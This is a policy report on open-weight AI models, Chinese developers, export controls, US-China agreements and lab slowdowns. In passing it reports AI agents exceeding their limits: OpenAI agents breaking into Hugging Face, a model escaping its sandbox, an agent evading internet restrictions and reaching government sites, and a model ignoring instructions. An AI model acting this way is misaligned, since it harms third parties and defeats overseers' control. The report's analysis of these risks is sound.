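| Kimi K3 | 32-step attack on a simulated network (average step reached) | 17 | Best American models: 28.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Complete an attack on a newer simulated network | 3 of 10 attempts | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to show that K3.1 Pro is better than Mythos 5, but they suggest the two are close. Each successful attack cost about $42. None of these networks had people defending it, and AISI cautioned that the results don't necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

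Other testers have also found large gains. The security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model. It also reported that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)).

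### How a release weakens an agreement

Suppose the three leaders agree to keep any model with a certain hacking ability from the public for a year. If an open developer reaches the same ability after five months and publishes its model, the agreement has delayed public access by five months instead of twelve. Anyone can then have that level of ability, whatever the leaders do. The leaders can slow further increases in publicly available ability, because followers learn from their work, but they can't undo the increases that have already happened.

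Open-weight models matter most for agreements to prevent misuse and less for agreements about training, such as a limit on how fast leaders build systems that might escape their control. An open model five months behind the leaders wouldn't make such a limit pointless, though the leaders would have to monitor the gap.

Open models also take customers from companies that hold back. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, which came out four months later. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. A leader can charge more as long as its model is clearly better. If it goes longer than its lead without releasing a better one, customers can get similar work for less than half the price.

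This makes restraint harder to sustain in the repeated game described earlier, where two companies each get 3 if both hold back, 5 for cheating alone and 1 if both race. Suppose an open developer takes customers whenever the two companies hold back, cutting each one's payoff for restraint from 3 to 2. The discount factor needed for cooperation then rises from 0.5 to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, so a company that was patient enough to cooperate before might no longer be.

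Finally, more companies have to agree. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong open-weight models. If each had an independent 20% chance of publishing a model above some danger limit in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. Persuading one of the seven never to do it lowers the figure only to 74%.

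The number of companies that matter may be smaller, since releasing a model changes little if a stronger one is already public. From June to December, each new leader in hacking among open models came from Zhipu or Moonshot. An agreement that included only these two would have limited the hacking ability of open models until a third company caught up with them.

### What defenders can do with a few months

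The organizations that got early access to Mythos Preview in April used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 at the end of August. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The defenders therefore had less than five months before anyone could download a model with similar ability.

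Once a flaw is found, someone has to write a repair, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it, which can take a hospital or a small firm much longer than five months. A leader's early access program therefore protects well-run organizations best.

In December AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network, which K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had both failed to break into. If open models stay four to seven months behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, one will be able to do the same between March and June 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

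So far there is little public evidence of harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which tool an attacker used, especially when no company has a record of the requests. It is even weaker evidence about future models that can defeat a well-defended network.

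### The case for release

Open weights let outsiders study a model without the developer's permission. CAISI needed no agreement with Zhipu to test GLM-5.2, and Zhipu couldn't redact the results. The evaluators at OpenAI, by contrast, see only what OpenAI shows them. Two weeks after the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the version Moonshot hosts with a copy running elsewhere without Moonshot's filter, and tested both for deception, willingness to refuse and dangerous knowledge. AISI also uses open weights to study how models work internally. None of this shows how a developer trained its model or uses it in private, so an open developer still needs inspectors for that.

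Users also benefit because they can run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to another company, adapt it to a task, and rely on it not to change. Lower prices attract more users. Moonshot adds that open models help organizations secure old software that receives little attention.

Hugging Face's experience in July is the best evidence for this argument. When it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on American closed models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2. Defenders often have to ask the same questions as attackers, and a model that refuses both leaves defenders worse off. Leaders could partly solve this by giving verified defenders more freedom, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for their strongest hacking models, but a company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

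Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, sees preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models. If only three companies had powerful AI, their managers and their government could decide who else gets to use it. The June order against Anthropic showed foreign customers that Washington could cut them off without warning. Nobody can cut off customers who run an open model on their own servers. They can depend on the model because its release can't be undone, which is also why releasing it is dangerous.

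But open weights spread power less widely than this suggests. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. A user therefore needs at least ten of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte H200 chips just to load the model. Most people will use a hosting company instead, and that company can refuse customers or cut them off. Countries that want independence from American firms also depend on a few Chinese firms continuing to publish their weights.

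People on both sides of the debate have commercial interests. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants more American open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Amodei urges caution about models that undercut Anthropic's prices. No study has measured whether the benefits of releasing a leading model exceed the harm, and the answer probably depends on what the model can do. Publishing a model that helps defenders find common flaws is easier to justify than publishing one that can break into a power company without human help.

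### Norms an open developer could accept

Testing before release is the most basic norm, and for an open model it has to cover what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals. OpenAI tested for this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that the model still fell short of the company's "High" danger level.

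Governments can also test a model before its weights are released if the developer first offers it through its own service. AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot's planned release of the weights. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes that Moonshot still released the weights as promised, though under a restrictive license. Such a license can deter companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but not criminals.

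Developers can filter training data to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters by removing text related to biological threats before training. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. It worked about as well as existing safeguards that suppress such knowledge, and was much harder to undo. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a request, so it needs other safeguards too.

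Later work is encouraging about larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that undoing data filtering takes orders of magnitude more compute than undoing other safeguards. In experiments by Rathi and Radford, filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, about 1/1,500 as many as Kimi K3.

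Developers of biology models already filter their training data. For Evo 2, which works with DNA, they left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and for ESM3-open they left out many viral proteins. It is less clear how well this protects the models, because further training can restore some of the missing ability.

Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on ordinary programming skill. Moonshot tried to do so in K3.1 Pro by removing hacking-related material from its training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than its predecessor and matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. One reason may be that filtering K3.1 Pro's later training, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes,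 couldn't remove what the underlying K3 had already learned.

Moonshot also aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rule lets it publish models with any cyber capability that a closed model already has, so its limit rises whenever a leading developer releases a model that is better at hacking. The rule also gives the leaders some influence, because if they slowed down and Moonshot kept to it, the cyber capability of Moonshot's open-weight models would have to grow more slowly too.

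In a staged release, a developer gives some users access before the public. Zhipu let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own service for 11 days before publishing the weights. In 2019, OpenAI released its much weaker GPT-2 over nine months, publishing progressively larger versions. Two weeks is enough to find an unexpected danger but not to repair the world's software. If open developers waited six months longer, defenders would have 10 to 13 months to prepare instead of four to seven.

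A developer could also publish most of its models and keep back only the most capable. Some companies already do this for commercial reasons. Alibaba published many of its Qwen3 models in 2025 but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, on its own servers, and OpenAI published gpt-oss while keeping its flagship models closed. If this became a norm, researchers and small businesses would lose little. Moonshot and Zhipu would lose more, because they attract users away from larger rivals by publishing their best models.

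### How the law treats open weights

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights under a free license doesn't have to prepare the technical documents that other developers must prepare for regulators and business customers. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a license that restricts commercial use or the number of users doesn't qualify. The exemption also ends once a model poses systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks like any other developer, and it must do most of this before publishing because it can't withdraw the model afterward.

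The guidelines are much weaker on people who alter a published model. Someone who does so normally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so the act's duties for model developers wouldn't apply to someone who did it, though criminal law would still apply to an attack.

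California's SB 53 treats open and closed models alike and doesn't forbid publishing either kind. Its heaviest duties depend on revenue as well as compute, so they don't yet apply to Zhipu, one of the most important open developers. CAISI puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million and says it has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate it would pass the law's $500 million threshold in 2028, and the full duties could apply from 2029, because the threshold is based on the previous year's revenue.

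No federal law limits the release of open weights. The Commerce Department recommended in 2024 that the government monitor the risks instead of restricting open models, and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish. By August 2026, Axios reported, the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. The administration has fewer options than it had against Mythos. American export controls generally don't cover software that anyone can freely obtain, and an order to an American company can't stop a Chinese one from publishing. The government could tell American websites and hosting companies to drop a dangerous model. That would keep many ordinary users from getting it, but not anyone who had already saved a copy or could download one from abroad.

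## How Chinese developers could be brought in or held back

The Chinese government can stop Moonshot or Zhipu from publishing a model, but American law can't. Other governments can slow these companies by limiting their access to chips and to the models they learn from, or they can try to persuade Beijing to impose binding rules on them.

### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch, and more than 700 services had done so by the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can therefore keep a product off the market, a power California does not have under SB 53.

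A Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out tests for AI models. It lists 31 risks, most of which concern a model's output, such as political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. In one test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A model could pass without anyone measuring whether it can break into a computer network.

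The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. A Chinese developer can train a powerful model and use it in its own research without registering it, so the law doesn't cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Officials have started to discuss the larger dangers. In September 2025 a standards committee under the regulator published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of human control and AI assistance with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The framework is only advice. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but doesn't specify what a developer must test. Still, China already has a system for approving models before launch, so adding a test of hacking ability would probably be easier there than in the United States.

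### What the companies test and report

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's government-backed Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and to try to make their models misbehave before release, much as Western companies had promised in Seoul. There is no penalty for breaking the commitments, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu had still not published a safety framework in June 2026.

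Chinese developers have a domestic example to copy. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety company, published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models against it and found that none crossed a red line. That result is too old to be much evidence about models that can now attack whole networks.

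Concordia AI has also run a monitoring platform since November 2025. It initially tested about 50 models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Outsiders can use it to compare developers that publish no such results, although it can't show how a company uses its models internally.

The companies' own reports cover refusals more than dangerous abilities. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and better with a separate filter screening its conversations. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the filter. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 described attempts to trick the model into harmful answers. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a model that sorts requests and answers by how harmful they are, but its technical report on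 Qwen3 gave no results for hacking or biological weapons.

Moonshot went further in October with its attempt to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but that was one company's voluntary choice.

### Chips in China and abroad

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers and the Chinese military. These controls affect the part of AI that is hardest to copy. Arbel and Tokson doubt that leads in AI last, but they name advanced lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips, as an exception where leads have held for decades.

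US limits on chip exports to China have changed several times. Nvidia designed the H800 chip to stay just within the 2022 rules, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The US government banned H800 exports to China in 2023, but in January 2026 it agreed to consider licenses for the H200, a more powerful chip.

Smugglers also get around the rules. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

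Renting chips abroad was easier, because no chip had to enter China. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in March 2025 four engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data to use about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop Chinese developers from renting advanced chips in data centers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a license for such chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To comply, data center owners have to know who their actual customers are. A Chinese developer could try to evade the rule by renting through a company registered elsewhere or by spreading its work over many small contracts. The rule is too new for anyone to know how often such attempts will succeed.

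An estimate by Epoch AI suggests how much Chinese developers could lose without Nvidia's chips. In November, Epoch estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centers for AI, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work per unit of energy. They have also been harder to train models on. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

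Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag shows that the controls haven't kept Chinese developers from following closely. Rented chips and distillation may partly explain how they have stayed close, and nobody knows how close they would be without the controls.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

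Suppose each major Moonshot model is two months behind the leaders when it comes out, and the lag then grows by a month every month until the next one. Moonshot would be five months behind on average if it released a model every six months, and eight months behind if it released one every twelve. The slower schedule would add about three months to the leaders' average lead, as much as their current lead over K3.1 Pro. They would gain more if Moonshot's models also came out weaker, and less if another Chinese developer with better access to chips took Moonshot's place.

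US export controls on chips have a long-term drawback because they give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and to find methods that need less compute, which other developers can then copy. If China eventually makes enough good chips, the United States will no longer be able to slow Chinese developers this way or obtain anything by offering to relax the controls.

### Access to the leaders' models

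Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. These limits are partly meant to prevent distillation. Chinese developers have got around them through resellers that open accounts under false identities. Anthropic said one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests.

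The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic counted in February averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could send that many requests in a few months, so to find the copying, a company has to look for groups of accounts sending similar questions in a coordinated way, not only for heavy users. Developers also share information about suspicious accounts, and several hide their models' raw reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model. These measures can't recover the answers that a follower has already collected.

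No public study has measured how much these defenses slow anyone down. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) calls distillation a commercial concern rather than a threat to national security. Anthropic does benefit commercially from any crackdown, but copying also shortens the time a leader can spend on safety.

The US government's June order against Anthropic was much blunter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts that the Commerce Department gave no specific reason beyond national security for barring foreign nationals. The two models were then unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans, and the outage was too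 short to slow Chinese developers much.

### Whether China makes slowing down impossible

Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei considered slowing AI fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. By September he had decided that democracies could slow down, but by no more than their companies' lead.

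On that view, a three-month lead would let American companies work at three-quarters of their normal speed for a year, if Chinese developers kept their pace. A longer lead would allow a longer slowdown, which is why Amodei wants chip controls, better security and action against distillation alongside pacing.

Amodei gives two reasons not to go further. Chinese projects that took the lead would run the same risk of losing control of AI that American companies are trying to avoid. If they succeeded anyway, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that governments could use powerful AI to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale.

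Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, highlighted the argument that slowing down only lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up. But Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said their proposal would otherwise look like an attempt to capture the regulators.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. To turn a better model into drones, a country also needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units, and it may lead in some of these and trail in others. Bauschard also points out that Amodei fears AI could escape human control, yet assumes in the passage on China that AI will obey whichever government builds it.

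A large American lead could itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed the United States was close to a lasting advantage. Arbel and Tokson describe this as a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive investment looks like a threat to the other.

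Negative language about China may also make cooperation harder. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. The study didn't test political leaders, so it is only indirect evidence about negotiations.

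Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. The Chinese framework discusses that danger, which supports Shultz's objection. But Amodei's argument depends only on Chinese developers continuing when American companies slow down, whether or not they care about the danger. No Chinese company has promised to stop.

Chinese competition is a strong objection to slowing down alone for years, but only a weak one if the slowdown lasts weeks. The objection is weaker still if followers depend on the leaders' work, because they would then slow down too. Writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research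 as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. But an early pause would use up some of the lead before anyone knew whether China would negotiate.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that a person must always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but they created no way to check whether either country complies.

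In a small practical step, President Trump and Xi agreed during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Chinese state media confirmed the AI channel the next day. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. The White House said the two had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

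A hotline could help in an emergency. If a swarm of American agents broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain what had happened, if the developer had noticed and told them. The announced agreement doesn't limit what any developer may build.

The channel could lead to more talks. Before the summit, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and to share some AI research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington policy institute, recommends that the governments use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Preparing early makes sense because inspectors would need tested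 methods before either side could rely on their inspections.

### From a ban on one use to a full pause

Amodei has discussed agreements ranging from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause in frontier development. He told CBS News that the United States and China could probably agree to the weapons ban. More ambitious agreements would require inspectors to see more.

| Agreement | What someone would have to check | What could go wrong |
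|---|---|---|
| No use of AI for biological weapons | Whether companies that make DNA refuse dangerous orders | A secret state program could make its own DNA |
| Reports of serious incidents | Whether each side reports what its developers know | Hiding an incident looks the same as not having one |
| Common tests before release | Whether developers run the tests properly and act on the results | Models used only inside a company escape the tests |
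| A limit on the speed of progress | How much compute companies use, and how much research their AI does | Better methods can raise capability without more compute |
| A full pause | Where nearly all advanced chips are and what they are doing | Hidden chips, and research that needs few chips |

A ban on using AI for biological weapons is hard to verify directly, because inspectors can't read every conversation with every model. But they can check the companies that make DNA to order, which can compare each order with the genes of known dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious ones. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, recommends that the American and Chinese governments both require this screening. If only the United States required it, a customer refused there could order from China, which has about 34% of the world's suppliers. The burden would fall mostly on DNA suppliers,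 so neither country would have to slow its AI companies.

Inspectors can test compliance with such a rule by placing orders themselves. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in 2023, 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. Inspectors could repeat this test to see whether an agreement was working, without access to anyone's AI models.

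A limit on the speed of progress would require far more access. Inspectors could start with compute, because large training runs need many chips for a long time. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations. Inspections every three months would give inspectors several chances to find the site before the run ended. But the site would draw only around 15 megawatts, which would make it hard to identify from satellite pictures alone, so inspectors would also need records of who had bought the chips.

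Compute records wouldn't show whether a company was using AI to find better training methods. Inspectors checking a limit on recursive self-improvement would have to see how companies use models internally. Anthropic doesn't show the design of its models even to METR, and it would be very unlikely to show more to a Chinese official. Inspectors whom both governments trust might instead report only whether a company had kept to the limit, but neither government has agreed to this.

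*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's AI. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of what DeepSeek used for V3.2. It would also restrict some research and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

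Sixteen chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 1,600 would need 18 days. The 16-chip limit therefore makes large secret training runs difficult, but it also requires monitoring many universities and small companies. As training methods improve, smaller runs also become dangerous, so the limits would have to be lowered unless the ban on research held.

On November 30 Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week later he said he would support one if it was verifiable and included China. The two statements are compatible if he thinks China won't accept verification. He still doubts that a halt would last and prefers a mix of regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation, according to *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026).

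### Why an enforceable agreement is out of reach for now

Chatham House, the London policy institute, thinks neither the United States nor China can currently accept an enforceable agreement. The United States has most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it has little reason to bind itself by treaty. China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes.

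International bodies can't bind AI developers to safety norms. The United Nations generally can't overrule its members on technology, and its consensus process tends to produce weak texts. Governments also lack the staff and computers to check companies' claims. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026. Countries that depend on American or Chinese technology often care more about keeping access to it than about limiting it. Chatham House also points to falling trust in scientific and public institutions, which makes it harder for governments to agree on what the risks are. It says a lasting international system may emerge only after a crisis.

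Some of these obstacles have shrunk. The US government has been willing to interfere with American AI companies since June, and it now has a channel with the Chinese government for incidents. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about catastrophic dangers, though it calls the evidence scattered. China's secrecy about weights matters less for models that its companies publish. That secrecy remains a serious obstacle to inspecting training and unreleased models, and a speed limit or a pause would require those inspections.

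Democracies could start with an agreement among themselves, as Amodei proposes. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that a closed group would struggle with verification and legitimacy, and that a biological weapon or an out-of-control AI could harm members and outsiders alike. A coalition could still bind all three leading developers, but not Moonshot or Zhipu.

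Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI progress in order to get a deal in which both sides slow down. Suppose Beijing most prefers racing with free access to chips, followed by an equal deal, then racing under tight chip controls, and lastly a deal that fixes it in second place. It would race if there were no controls. Tight controls would lead it to choose an equal deal over racing, but it would still race rather than accept second place.

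The threat works only if the United States would ease its export controls once China agreed to slow down and accepted inspection. Amodei wants to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If he means keeping them even after a deal, China would have much less reason to sign one.

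## What the leading companies have done to slow down together

No government limits how fast AI may advance, so any slowdown in 2026 has come from the companies themselves. Campaigners had asked for a slowdown since 2023, and a research paper from that year describes step by step how rival companies could stop together.

### Two proposals from 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The signers wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer agreed to pause. One signer, Elon Musk, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

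Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't deceive people well or act by themselves for long. He compares studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he now thinks extra time would be useful.

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a pause that starts when a model fails a test:

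1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. Developers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

The third step removes much of the penalty for reporting a failed test, because the company's rivals would stop too instead of overtaking it. But a false alarm would do more damage, since it would stop several companies instead of one. And a company that expects a failure to halt everyone's work may test less thoroughly.

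Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, or all hire the same auditor. Alternatively, a law could require them to test and pause. Alaga and Schuett warned that competition law might hinder agreements between rivals.

### From July to September 2026

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They asked the US government for help with the tools for a slowdown but didn't ask any company to slow down. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

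The next month, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, August 18, 2026).

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face could be a preview of something worse. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents might use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

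His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Then companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders verify a slowdown but doesn't cause one.

The endorsements came within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

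None of these endorsements included a number, a date or a definition of "slow". Musk endorsed the essay as a whole, Altman the need for pacing and Hassabis the general direction. All three could keep their word while disagreeing about whether anyone had to postpone a training run.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also held talks with one another about slowing down but have not announced a common limit. Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, and an antitrust suit has since added to that difficulty.

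### What each company has done

On November 30, eleven weeks after his first essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. He said no safety incident had prompted the decision. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

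Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The transfers are a substantial sacrifice, and a company couldn't easily undo them in a week.

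Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every company.

A few hours later OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for requiring companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They wrote that common standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind.

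They didn't say who would enforce the limits or mention a role for government, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a TechCrunch report. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the essay a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is harsh, since the principles would limit companies if someone attached numbers to them, but nobody has done so so far.

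OpenAI revealed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. 凤凰网 links the pause to a series of incidents. In one, an agent in training got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and used a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. In others, agents gained unauthorized access to government websites. The September pause may have continued the one that Heath reported in August.

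| Company | What its leaders have endorsed | What it is publicly known to have done to slow down |
|---|---|---|
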